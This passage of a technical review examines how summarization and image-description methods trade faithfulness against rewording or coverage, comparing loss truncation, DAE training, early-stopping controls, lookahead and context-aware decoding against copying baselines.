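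The unconstrained CNN and Daily Mail model scores (2 × 91.2 + 17.6)/3 = 66.7. Under the strongest penalty, the same model scores (2 × 76.7 + 70.8)/3 = 74.7, so the setting with the most errors gets the highest score of the four. A program that copies whole sentences in order has perfect faithfulness and a MINT of zero, and it scores 66.7, the same as the unconstrained model.

The ranking depends on the weight. Dreyer and colleagues give faithfulness twice the weight of rewording because it matters more, and cite other work that also doubles the weight of the more important of two measures. If faithfulness counted three times as much as rewording, the milder penalty would rank first, and if it counted ten times as much, the setting that rewards copying would. The data give no reason to prefer one of these weights, so reporting the two numbers separately, or comparing faithfulness at equal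 MINT, is more informative.

The comparison with search is also imperfect. People want a search engine to find all the relevant results, so low recall is a failure, but a reader may not lose anything when a summary uses the article's own words.

### Is rewording worth having?

Dreyer and colleagues call abstractiveness "a desirable stylistic property". They tested this by asking people to compare unconstrained summaries with summaries reworded under the milder penalty. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, people found the reworded summaries more informative (46.5 to 36.5 percent of judgments) and slightly more coherent (39.2 to 36.7 percent). For Multi-News, they found the unconstrained summaries more informative (39.8 to 34.7 percent) but the reworded ones more coherent (39.8 to 35.8 percent). For XSum, where the penalty barely changed MINT, about 65 percent of judgments were ties.

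These preferences support some rewording in a model that otherwise copies nearly everything. Nobody compared summaries written under the strongest penalty, which had the best adjusted score, so the preferences aren't evidence for using it. The instructions told people that a more informative summary is closer to the human-written one. Since the human summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles reword a good deal (their MINT is 59.6 percent), that instruction may have favored the penalized summaries.

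Other comparisons give rewording less support. Zhang and colleagues, who hired the freelance writers, expected rewording to fit more facts into the same number of words. But when people compared summaries of about 50 words, they found the freelancers' more informative than Instruct Davinci's, which copied much more from the articles, only 51.1 percent of the time. One judge had also written heavily reworded summaries for the study, but still preferred the model's summaries 57 percent of the time. Goyal and colleagues found that readers preferred GPT-3's summaries to BRIO's both for CNN articles, where GPT-3 reworded more than BRIO, and for BBC articles, where it reworded less.

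People who write summaries tend to reword. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that people writing very short scientific summaries used more new wording than every language model tested. A writer who has to fit a paper into a sentence or two may have to reword, since few sentences in the paper say everything that matters. If the rewording is only a means to brevity, a reader might be just as happy with a copied sentence that was equally short and complete.

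Copying is an advantage for some purposes. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, argue that medical answers should quote their source directly, because the quoted text is then its own evidence. Their strictest method only selects relevant sentences and puts them in order. With Mistral 7B, this method's answers had an average perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is, often used as a rough sign of poor fluency) of 47, compared with 21 when the model could revise its answer while still copying heavily. Sentences taken from different places often lack the connecting words that a reader needs. Rewording makes such text readable, and fairly little of it was enough in the revised answers.

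I would therefore treat rewording as a way to get shorter, clearer or better-connected text, and measure those qualities directly where possible.

### What word overlap misses

Counting shared words also fails to distinguish paraphrase from synthesis, which combines information from several places. Replacing "ferry" with "vessel" raises MINT but requires no understanding of the story. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, one source sentence says that Capybara Joejoe lives in Las Vegas and the next says that "he" has almost 60,000 followers on Instagram. The summary "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" consists entirely of copied words, but writing it requires working out who "he" is. Synthesis can also introduce errors. Given a source saying that the world's oldest person had died and that she was born on March 5, 1898, another system wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898".

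Zhang and colleagues labelled ten pairs of summaries by hand and found that both the freelancers and Instruct Davinci often combined sentences. This similarity is not visible from their fragment densities, which differ greatly. The freelancers differed mainly in replacing words and in making statements more general or more specific.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, propose measures that account for the lengths of the summary and the source and compare how much the summary and the reference reword the source. For that comparison, they cube the share of the summary's words that aren't in the source, then divide by the same quantity for the reference. A ratio of 1 means equal rewording. When they use two-word sequences instead of single words, they treat a ratio above 2 as a high risk of hallucination. This threshold flagged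 22 of 50 summaries that a model trained on XSum wrote for CNN and Daily Mail articles. They didn't have people check whether those summaries were unfaithful.

Comparing with the reference is useful because it shows whether a model rewords more than the human writer did. But the new measures still count shared words, so a paraphrase with the same meaning counts as abstraction, as Katwe and colleagues acknowledge. For the ferry story, the single-word version of their ratio would be about ten times as high for the correct summary about the lifeboats as for the false one about the hospital, regardless of the reference.

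## Testing whether proposed methods beat plain copying

If a summarizer becomes more faithful whenever it copies more, as Dreyer and colleagues found by changing how their models decoded, a lower error rate is weak evidence for a new method. The method may have made the model better at rewording, or it may only have made it copy more. To distinguish these, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, compare each method with a control, an ordinary summarizer that copies just as much. They call the difference in faithfulness "effective faithfulness".

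### Drawing the trade-off curve

The test uses Gigaword, where a model reads the first sentence of a news story (about 31 words) and writes a headline of about eight words. Ladhak and colleagues avoided CNN and Daily Mail articles because the reference summaries copy so much, and XSum because so many of its references contain hallucinations. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the word coverage of each human headline in the training data, which has 3.8 million pairs.
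2. Sort the pairs by coverage and split them into four groups of roughly equal size (quartiles), from Q1, where the headlines copy least, to Q4, where they copy most.
3. Train a separate BART model on each quartile in the ordinary way. These four models are the controls.
4. Have each control write headlines for 200 articles, and ask three crowdworkers per headline whether the article supports everything in it. The faithfulness score is the percentage of the 600 votes that say it does.
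5. Plot each control's coverage against its faithfulness, and join the points to make the trade-off curve.

A method improves effective faithfulness if it lies above this curve. The controls scored as follows.

| Score | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word coverage (%) | 50.25 | 60.57 | 73.64 | 86.94 |
| Faithfulness (%) | 71.83 | 79.50 | 86.67 | 89.17 |

A ten-point increase in coverage raises faithfulness by about seven points between Q1 and Q2 but only about two between Q3 and Q4, so a model that already copies three-quarters of its words gains little faithfulness by copying more.

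If we use the Q3 model for a randomly chosen half of the articles and the Q4 model for the rest, the result will, on average, lie halfway along the straight line between their points. A method below the line therefore does worse than choosing at random between two ordinary models.

Ladhak and colleagues also ran the test on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, but their reported results are inconsistent. The ordinary model's faithfulness is 82.52 in one table, 88.28 in another and 86.94 in a third, so only the Gigaword scores are a safe basis for conclusions. The WikiHow examples still show how the controls change the output. For an article about outsourcing, the Q1 model wrote "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers", while the Q4 model, using only words from the article, wrote "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work".

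### Two ways to ignore bad references

Ladhak and colleagues tested two training methods, both of which try to stop a model from learning the unsupported details in its references.

Loss truncation, by Kang and Hashimoto, skips whole training examples. The model first trains normally on all examples, since it can learn to write fluently even from a headline with an invented weekday. The program then tracks the losses of recent examples and skips any in the highest fraction, c. High loss is a useful warning sign because, in Kang and Hashimoto's hand-sorted sample, more than 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained facts missing from the text.

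On Gigaword they set c to 0.6, so the program skipped about 60 percent of the examples. Only about 35 percent of the headlines needed outside facts, which means that at least two in five of the skipped headlines were probably fine. Kang and Hashimoto support their method with an inequality:

TV² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²

TV (total variation distance) measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's headlines from human ones. It ranges from 0, when the judge can do no better than guess, to 1, when the judge is always right. KL measures how badly the model fits the examples that remain. The inequality is useful when c is small. But at c = 0.6, the setting they used, the last two terms already add up to 1.56. TV can never exceed 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing there, and only experiments can justify that setting.

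In Kang and Hashimoto's experiment, crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The new method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model that searched for the most likely headline and 3.63 for the human headlines. The new method also drew many candidate headlines and kept one from the most probable tenth, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from loss truncation. Kang and Hashimoto say their approach favors easily predicted headlines. A headline that repeats the article is easy to predict, so the method probably also increases copying.

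Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, skip single words instead. They use a classifier called DAE (dependency arc entailment), which checks the grammatical links between the words of a summary. In one of their examples, the article supports the link between "seven" and "games", but not the link between "arrested" and "games", because nobody arrested the games. The training loss then becomes

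loss = −Σ Mᵢ log P(wᵢ)

where Mᵢ is 0 if DAE flags word i as unsupported and 1 otherwise.

In the ferry example, the reference includes the name "Marlin", which the article never gives. Loss truncation has to keep or skip the whole sentence, while DAE training can skip "Marlin" and still learn from "ran aground off Oban". DAE training may also skip "ferry", because a word counts as unsupported if any of its links is unsupported. In a test on XSum summaries, DAE caught 84 percent of the unsupported words, but 38 percent of the words it flagged were supported.

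Goyal and Durrett trained summarizers on XSum and tested them on 50 articles, with seven people judging each summary. The average faithfulness score was 46.5 percent with DAE training, 39.1 percent with loss truncation and 37.4 percent with neither. They didn't report how much each system copied, although they mention that other researchers had used a similar formula to encourage copying.

### Where the methods fall

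On Gigaword, loss truncation raised faithfulness from 83.33 to 87.17 percent, but it also raised coverage from 76.12 to 79.55 percent. That coverage is 44 percent of the way from Q3 (73.64) to Q4 (86.94), so the expected faithfulness on the curve is 86.67 + 0.44 × 2.50, or about 87.8 percent. Loss truncation is 0.6 points below that. The same calculation gives the other differences in this table.

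| System | Word coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training on all the data | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.7 | +2.5 |
| Oracle | 63.55 | 98.00 | 81.1 | +16.9 |

Neither training method beat the controls. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from extra copying, but their Gigaword results don't quite support that. Loss truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points, and judging by the curve, extra copying accounts for only about 0.6 of them. Most of the gain came from closing the gap between the ordinary model and the curve.

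Surprisingly, the Q3 control was 3.3 points more faithful than the ordinary model, even though it copied less and trained on a quarter of the data. This is probably because sorting headlines by coverage also cleans the data. A weekday that isn't in the article lowers a headline's coverage, so unsupported details should collect in the low-coverage quartiles, and the Q3 and Q4 models never train on the worst of them. If so, the controls benefit from cleaner data as well as from copying. Loss truncation and DAE training did about as well as this very simple filter, which is disappointing for methods that take more work, but it doesn't mean that their gains came only from copying.

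The differences are also small. With 600 votes per system, loss truncation falls short of the curve by about four votes and DAE training by about seven. Ladhak and colleagues report no margins of error, but if all the votes were independent, a score near 87 percent would have a standard error of 1.4 points, or about eight votes. The actual error is probably larger, because the three votes on each headline are not independent. So the two methods could be on the curve or slightly above it.

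DAE training may also have done worse because its classifier worked poorly on headlines and skipped the wrong words. When Goyal and Durrett trained the classifier on XSum summaries and tested it on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, its balanced accuracy was only 55.9 percent, little better than guessing.

A comparison at equal coverage would also help in judging newer methods. Iyer and Caragea, whose decoder favors two-word sequences from the article, accept less rewording in exchange for faithfulness. They argue that this is a good trade partly because the remaining new words match the reference slightly more often (4.9 percent instead of 4.8 for single words, and 3.6 percent instead of 3.2 for two-word sequences). These figures don't show whether an ordinary model that copied as much would be just as faithful.

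### Picking the best of four summaries

Before building their own method, Ladhak and colleagues tested how well the four controls could do if the best of their headlines were chosen for each article. They used an "oracle", a procedure that relies on human judgments to pick the headline that the most annotators called faithful, breaking ties in favor of the one that copies least. The oracle reached 98 percent faithfulness at 63.55 percent coverage, about 17 points above the curve.

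For nearly every article, at least one of four ordinary models had written a headline that people accepted, often one with a fair amount of rewording. The trade-off holds on average over many articles, but an individual headline can avoid it. But the oracle doesn't show that a program can find these headlines, because it uses the judgments that a program would have to predict. The 98 percent is also probably too high, because the same votes choose the headline and grade it. If annotators wrongly accept an unfaithful headline, the oracle may pick it and count it as faithful. New annotators would probably reject more of the chosen headlines.

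Another oracle kept the ordinary model's headline unless most annotators had rejected it, in which case it switched to a control that copies more. Faithfulness rose from 83.33 to 89.57 percent, while coverage, which measures copying, rose by only 1.6 points. Improving faithfulness therefore takes little extra copying if the切换 happens only where the rewording went wrong.

The selector is meant to do this without human help. Ladhak and colleagues started with FactCC, a classifier that estimates whether an article supports a summary, and trained it further on the judgments they had collected for the four controls. They did this in ten rounds, each time training on nine-tenths of the data and choosing headlines for the remaining tenth. For each article, the selector discards candidates that score below a threshold and picks the remaining one that copies least.

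In its main setting, the selector was slightly more faithful than the ordinary model (84.17 percent compared with 83.33) and had much lower coverage (64.58 compared with 76.12). One WikiHow article recommended water and sometimes Gatorade for people with bowel disease. The ordinary model wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated." The selector's choice replaced "water" with "fluids", a new word that fits the article slightly better.

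The advantage over the curve is modest, at 2.5 points or about 15 votes. Ladhak and colleagues tried six thresholds, and by the same interpolation all six were above the curve, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. That is encouraging, but the results are not independent because the selector chose from the same headlines each time. The advantage was smallest at the strictest threshold, where coverage was about the same as with loss truncation. In the main setting, the selector's advantage was about a seventh of the oracle's.

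It also needs more than its rivals do, since it requires running four summarizers and collecting human judgments for the new kind of text. The judgments are needed for additional training, without which FactCC worked poorly. Loss truncation needs no human judgments.

### The same problem in image descriptions

A model that describes photographs can't copy its source, but it can avoid errors by mentioning fewer things. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that try to reduce hallucination while a trained model is writing. They applied each method to three models of about 7 billion parameters each.

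Their main measure is CHAIR. A program compares the objects named in a description with a list people made of the objects in the photograph. Suppose the list has a dog, a ball and a bench, and the description mentions a dog, a ball and a cat. One of the three mentions is wrong, so the error rate per mention (CHAIRi) is 33 percent. The other version, CHAIRs, is the share of descriptions with at least one wrong object. Object recall is the share of listed objects that the description mentions, which is two out of three in this example. A second test, AMBER, pairs its error rates with Cover, a measure similar to object recall.

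For the model LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIRs and object recall had a correlation of 0.73, so settings with fewer errors also tended to mention fewer of the objects actually present. This is based on only seven points (ordinary decoding and the six methods), and the correlation falls to about 0.47 without the method that had the highest recall. But the published scores for the other two models give correlations of about 0.90 and 0.79, so the pattern is probably real.

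Most methods either reduced errors and lost recall, or gained recall and made more errors. CEI reduced the share of InstructBLIP's descriptions with errors from 50.8 to 30.4 percent, but recall fell from 75.7 to 69.2 percent. VCD raised LLaVA-NeXT's recall from 64.7 to 69.9 percent, but the share of descriptions with errors rose from 33.0 to 42.6 percent.

In Fazli and colleagues' table, CAAC achieved both fewer errors and marginally higher recall with LLaVA-NeXT, although they write that no method did both. Errors fell from 33.0 to 30.0 percent, which is 15 fewer descriptions with errors on 500 images, while recall barely rose, from 64.7 to 64.8 percent. With the older LLaVA-1.5, CAAC reduced errors by 8.4 points but also lowered recall by 5.2 points.

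### Stopping early as a control

A correlation across methods doesn't show how many errors the original model would make if it simply described less. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured this for four versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other researchers had trained to prefer accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

As a control, Lee made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant to the score of the marker that ends a description. The model always takes the highest-scoring word, so the constant can change where a description ends but not the words before that point. Lee could therefore generate each description once and calculate where any given constant would have ended it. Varying the constant gives a curve of error rate against recall, much like Ladhak and colleagues' curve of faithfulness against coverage.

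The original model had a CHAIRi of 14.4 percent and a recall of 80.5 percent. The table compares three of the trained versions with the original model after Lee made it stop early enough to match their recall.

| Trained version | Recall (%) | CHAIRi (%) | Original model at the same recall | Share of the gain reproduced by stopping early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 61% |
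| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 77% |
| CSR | 66.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 86% |

RLAIF-V reduced the error rate by 11.0 points, and stopping early reduced it by 6.7 points, or 61 percent of that reduction. On another 500 photographs from the same collection, the three shares were 58, 61 and 74 percent. The fourth version, HA-DPO, had a small gain that was no longer measurable at equal recall.

Some of the improvement is real, especially for RLAIF-V. Its remaining advantage is 4.3 points (95 percent interval 2.6 to 6.1), and on AMBER, where its coverage hardly fell, stopping early reproduced only 20 percent of its gain. Lee also measured the probability each trained version assigned to the objects in the original model's descriptions. RLAIF-V lowered the probability of hallucinated objects much more than that of real ones, and most of this difference disappeared when Lee substituted a different photograph,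 so RLAIF-V was using the image. The other versions showed only small differences, which didn't depend on having the right image.

As with the headline controls, the result depends on the choice of control. Asking the original model for a brief description gave an error rate of 11.5 percent, while early stopping gave 13.2 percent at the same recall. That difference could be due to chance, but a similar one on AMBER was statistically clear, so early stopping is probably not the best the original model can do without more training.

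Lee tried to recover the missing objects by making the trained versions write longer descriptions, but the three in the table regained only 2 to 9 percent of their lost recall. Between 94 and 96 percent of the added object mentions were of kinds the description had already named.

Lee then tried adding sentences such as "There is also a handbag in the image" for objects that the original model had named with high confidence and the trained version had left out. This brought recall to within a point of the original model's, but more than half of the added objects were wrong. For CHAIR-DPO, the share of distinct objects that were hallucinated rose from 7.6 to 25.0 percent, close to the original model's 26.9. RLAIF-V stayed further below the original, at 21.6 percent. Lee does not claim that the descriptions still read well with these stock sentences at the end.

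### Is equal length enough?

Researchers often defend a method by showing that its outputs are as long as before. Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) do this for their training method, INFUSE, in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*. They observed that hiding parts of a photograph can greatly change a model's internal representation of it. INFUSE makes 100 heavily masked copies of each training image, averages their representations, and trains the model to make its representation of the full image similar to that average. It also pulls the representation of the model's text toward that of a human-corrected description and away from that of a description with hallucinations. A second stage matches images with their corrected descriptions.

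On the Object HalBench test, INFUSE reduced the share of LLaVA-1.6's responses with hallucinated objects from 14.1 to 4.9 percent. The average length stayed at 164 tokens, so the improvement doesn't come from shorter responses, as Sarker and colleagues note. But object recall fell from 55.0 to 51.1 percent, which means the responses mentioned fewer of the objects in the image.

The other studies also found that descriptions can lose content without getting shorter. In Fazli and colleagues' tests, AGLA reduced errors and left the length of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions almost unchanged (173.0 and 173.2 tokens), but recall fell by 5.3 points. RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer than the original model's (93 words compared with 90), yet they named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. When Lee matched the models by length instead of recall, stopping early seemed to explain none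 of RLAIF-V's gain, 14 percent of CHAIR-DPO's and 22 percent of CSR's.

Length is a poor control because a description can be long just by repeating itself. More than half of the object mentions in Lee's study repeated something the same description had already named. Repetition can also improve the score. If a description mentions a real dog nine times and an imaginary cat once, its CHAIRi is 10 percent, although one of the two things it names doesn't exist.

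For INFUSE, the AMBER results are better evidence than the matching lengths because saying less can't explain them. LLaVA-1.6's error rate per mention fell from 8.3 to 3.1 percent while its coverage of the objects in the image rose from 61.0 to 68.1 percent, and the other two models that Sarker and colleagues trained also improved on both measures. Most of the improvement came with the second stage. Before that, stabilizing the representations had reduced LLaVA-1.6's error rate only to 6.8 percent and slightly lowered its coverage. On Object HalBench, where recall fell, we would need a curve like Lee's to know how much LLaVA-1.6 would have improved just by stopping early.

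## Steering word choice while the text is written

Dreyer and colleagues' penalty on copied fragments changed a summarizer's wording during decoding, without changing the trained model. Other researchers alter decoding to make the text more faithful. They also leave the model unchanged, so they need no new summaries to train on.

### Greedy choice, beam search and sampling

The simplest procedure, greedy choice, takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss a more probable text that begins with a slightly less probable word. Suppose a summarizer of our ferry story gives "Ferry" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Lifeboats" 0.4. The most probable next word has a probability of 0.4 after "Ferry" and 0.7 after "Lifeboats". Greedy choice starts with "Ferry" and produces a pair with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, although the best pair starting with "Lifeboats" has probability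 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial texts at each step and extending all of them.

Sampling draws the next token at random. Nucleus sampling, a common version, draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen p, such as 0.9. Greedy choice and beam search each give the same summary of an article every time. Sampling gives varied summaries, but it sometimes picks a word to which the model gave a low probability.

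*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how each procedure affects faithfulness. BART models trained on XSum and on CNN and Daily Mail articles generated the summaries, and people judged summaries of 200 articles from each collection. The judges also picked the most and least informative of five summaries. A method's informativeness score is the percentage of times it was picked as most informative minus the percentage of times it was picked as least informative.

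| Decoding | XSum: no factual error | CNN and Daily Mail: no factual error | XSum: informativeness | CNN and Daily Mail: informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy choice | 45.0% | 92.5% | 3.0 | −8.2 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 32.0% | 81.5% | −20.5 | −23.8 |
| Beam search, 10 texts | 43.5% | 98.0% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Beam search, then ranking | 49.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 98.5% | 17.7 | 31.0 |

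Sampling did worst on every measure. The XSum result may exaggerate the harm, because the automatic scores there hardly changed between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. A p of 0.1 should come close to greedy choice, as it did on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the setting may not have taken effect on XSum. Results worsened more gradually with PEGASUS, another summarizer trained on XSum, where the DAE classifier flagged 68 percent of summaries at p = 0.1 and 76 percent at p = 0.9.

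Beam search helped on CNN and Daily Mail articles but not on XSum, where the most probable summary often includes the kind of unsupported detail that the model learned to add from the reference summaries. But better summaries were often available. As Wan and colleagues kept more candidate summaries, the best faithfulness score among them rose steadily, while the score of the most probable one barely moved. Their ranking method therefore runs beam search as usual, then picks the finished summary with the highest weighted combination of scores from four automatic checkers. On XSum, this raised the share of summaries without errors from 43.5 to 49.5 percent.

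### Looking ahead to the finished summary

Ranking can only choose among the summaries that beam search happens to finish. Wan and colleagues' other method, lookahead, brings faithfulness into the choice of each word:

1. Take the five most probable next tokens.
2. For each one, let the model complete the summary by greedy choice.
3. Score each completed summary for faithfulness.
4. Add that score, multiplied by a weight w, to the logarithm of the text's probability so far.
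5. Use the totals to decide which tokens to keep, discard the trial completions, and repeat at the next position.

In their example, the model gives "World", which leads to an unfaithful summary, a higher probability than "British", which leads to a faithful one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3 and the finished summaries score 0.89 and 0.91 for faithfulness. With w = 55, the weight they used for XSum, "World" scores log 0.5 + 55 × 0.89 = 48.3 and "British" scores log 0.3 + 55 × 0.91 = 48.8, so the method picks "British".

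Scoring complete summaries worked better than scoring unfinished text. Wan and colleagues found that DAE flagged 65.4 percent of XSum summaries under greedy choice, 64.1 percent when they scored only the unfinished text, and 60.5 percent when they scored complete summaries.

The faithfulness score that Wan and colleagues used in lookahead compares each word of the summary with the most similar word in the article. A copied word is a very close match, so the method partly rewards copying. On the 200 XSum articles, the share of summaries without errors rose from 43.5 to 56.5 percent, a relative increase of 29.9 percent, while MINT, the measure of rewording, fell by 7.3 percent in relative terms. Wan and colleagues point out that the gain is four times the loss. That ratio is hard to interpret because the two percentages refer to different scales, and it doesn't show how much copying alone would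 have improved faithfulness.

Lookahead seems to do more than make the model copy, judging by a rough comparison with Dreyer and colleagues' experiment, which also used BART trained on XSum. When they rewarded copying, MINT, which measures rewording, fell by about 6 points and faithfulness rose by about 6. Their strongest reward for copying lowered MINT by 25 points but raised faithfulness by only about 8. If Wan and colleagues' model started from a similar MINT, lookahead lowered it by about 6 points and raised faithfulness by 13. With 200 articles and different judges, the extra gain could still be due to chance.

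Judges also rated these summaries the most informative of the five on both collections, although they agreed with one another only weakly on this. ROUGE-L fell, from 37.1 to 35.3 on XSum, but XSum's references are a poor standard for the reasons already described. Wan and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate fluency.

A variant of this method rewards both faithfulness and rewording by replacing the faithfulness score with 0.75 × faithfulness + 0.25 × MINT. On XSum, this restored some of the rewording with a small loss of faithfulness. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, its summaries contained slightly more rewording and were still more faithful than those of plain beam search.

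The main drawback is the amount of computation. A 20-token summary requires up to 100 trial completions for every text in the beam, and the program discards nearly all of them. Wan and colleagues report 3.00 seconds per summary for lookahead and 0.39 for greedy choice, and a full run on XSum took 33 hours, compared with about 4 for ordinary beam search. To avoid this extra computation, they trained a new model on summaries written with lookahead. It needed only 0.49 seconds per summary with greedy choice and kept about half of the improvement on DAE, but this approach requires training, which lookahead alone does not.

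### Comparing word scores with and without the source

A cheaper idea is to find out which words the source makes more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the same model twice at each step, once with the source and once without it. Their method, context-aware decoding, combines the two sets of raw word scores, from which a model calculates its probabilities:

new score = (1 + α) × score with source − α × score without source

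In terms of probabilities, this is the same as giving each word the weight P_with × (P_with / P_without)^α and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. When α is 0, nothing changes. A larger α shifts probability toward words that the source makes more likely and away from words the model would have written anyway.

Shi and colleagues' example is a question about how many World Cups Argentina has won. The document lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model LLaMA, whose training data was older, still answers "Two". With invented probabilities for three possible answers, the calculation looks like this:

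| Word | Without source | With source | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two | 80% | 50% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| three | 10% | 40% | 61.8% | 79.5% |
| several | 10% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

For α = 1, "two" has a weight of 0.5²/0.8 = 0.31 and "three" has a weight of 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6, so "three" now ranks first. The document had made "three" four times as likely, but still less likely than "two". Any α above about 0.12 would put "three" first.

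Context-aware decoding worked well when a document contradicted the model's memory. On NQ-Swap, a test set that replaces the answer in each document with a random name or other entity, LLaMA 30B gave the document's answer 9.6 percent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 percent with context-aware decoding at α = 1. At α = 0.5, summaries also scored higher on FactKB, an automatic measure of faithfulness, rising from 76.8 to 87.8 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 47.7 to 66.4 for XSum. One XSum article reported an actor's death without giving his age. Ordinary decoding added "aged 82", while context-aware decoding wrote that he was best known for two series mentioned in the article.

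Part of the gain in summaries may come from reducing randomness. Shi and colleagues compared their method with nucleus sampling. The method multiplies scores by 1.5, which concentrates probability on the top words even if the scores without the source are all equal. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) compared the same method with greedy choice, using the newer Llama 3 70B. Under the method, the automatic faithfulness score fell slightly for CNN and Daily Mail articles (91.4 to 91.0) and for XSum (85.3 to 84.3), but rose from 76.7 to 83.9 in a test where the model had to summarize one topic from a meeting. The different model may explain some of the difference from the earlier results.

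### When amplifying the source does harm

The formula lowers the score of a word the model already expects, even if the expectation is right and the source agrees with it. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. With ordinary decoding, the model correctly answered Michael Gambon both without the document and with it, and the document confirmed the name. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris.

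When Wang and colleagues edited documents to agree with Llama 3 70B's own answers, accuracy fell from 88.2 percent with greedy decoding to 64.0 percent with context-aware decoding. On documents that contradicted the model's memory, context-aware decoding raised accuracy from 51.6 to 79.6 percent. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) also reports an average loss of 13.6 percent where there was no conflict.

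Fluency can suffer because the formula divides by a word's probability without the source, which may be tiny. Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.90 without the source and 0.95 with it, while a stray word has 0.0001 without it and 0.01 with it. At α = 1, the right word's weight is 0.95²/0.90, or about 1.00, and the stray word's is 0.01²/0.0001, which is also 1.00. The two words are now about equally likely, although the right word was 95 times as likely before the adjustment.

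Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* that models fail in different ways at this setting. After correctly answering "Sudan" to a question about pyramids, Llama 3 8B went on copying the document. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too soon, shortening "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral 7B sometimes wrote strings of underscores or fragments of web pages. Where both the document and the model's memory were right, accuracy fell from 65 to 21 percent for Llama, from 86 to 36 percent for Qwen and from 83 to 25 percent for Mistral.

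These figures overstate the number of wrong answers because Jiang and colleagues required an exact match, so a long answer starting with "Sudan" counted as wrong. But strict scoring doesn't fully explain the errors. Tao and Agrawal had GPT-4o mini judge Llama 3.1 8B's answers by meaning, and context-aware decoding still lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 75.6 percent when the documents restated the correct answer.

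An incorrect document can also override a model's correct background knowledge. Given a document that names Lyon as the capital of France, the models answered "Lyon". Ordinary decoding already produced that answer, so amplification only strengthened an existing tendency. Repeating the document's error would count as faithful in a summary, but it is a factual mistake in an answer to a question about the world.

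Several newer methods try to amplify the source only when needed. Wang and colleagues set α separately for each token, according to how much the probabilities with and without the source differ. This nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy on documents that agree with the model's memory (86.4 percent, compared with 88.2 for greedy choice), but accuracy on conflicting documents reached only 62.8 percent instead of 79.6. Jiang and colleagues also let the decoder move back toward the model's memory when the model is less confident with the document than without it. Llama 3 8B then resisted false documents 33 percent of the time instead of 4.5. That helps with unreliable documents, but in a summary it could bring back the outside details that amplifying the source was meant to remove.

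Tao and Agrawal's decoder ignores the document when the two sets of probabilities are similar and the model is confident without it. Otherwise it mostly uses ordinary decoding with the document, and it amplifies the document's influence for only 1 to 2 percent of tokens. A version without amplification did about as well in a small test, so amplification seems to contribute little. The size of the method's advantage is uncertain, because with misleading documents it answered 66 percent of questions correctly in the main results but only 31 percent in the small test.

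None of these studies of context-aware decoding measured copying. Favoring words that the source makes more likely should also favor the source's own wording. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the supposed summary began by repeating a line of the meeting transcript, then continued in the same style with a speech by an official whom the transcript didn't mention. These methods also need a score for every candidate word, and many companies don't provide those scores to outside users, so Tao and Agrawal could test GPT-5.2 only with ordinary decoding.

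### Rewarding two-word sequences from the source

BLooP, Iyer and Caragea's bonus for two-word sequences from the article, runs the model only once per step. Before decoding starts, it lists every pair of neighboring tokens within the article's sentences. At each step, it looks up the last token written and boosts every token that follows it somewhere in the article:

new score = old score + α, if the article contains the pair (last token, candidate)

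In the ferry story, for instance, "aground" gets the bonus after "ran". The twentyfold increase in odds mentioned earlier for Llama 3.1 8B comes from α = 3. For Gemma 2 9B, Iyer and Caragea used α = 6, which multiplies the odds by about 400. When the model's first choice would end the summary, they skip the bonus so that it doesn't prolong the text. The lookup takes almost no time, whereas lookahead has to generate whole summaries at the same point, and they considered it too slow for models with billions of parameters.

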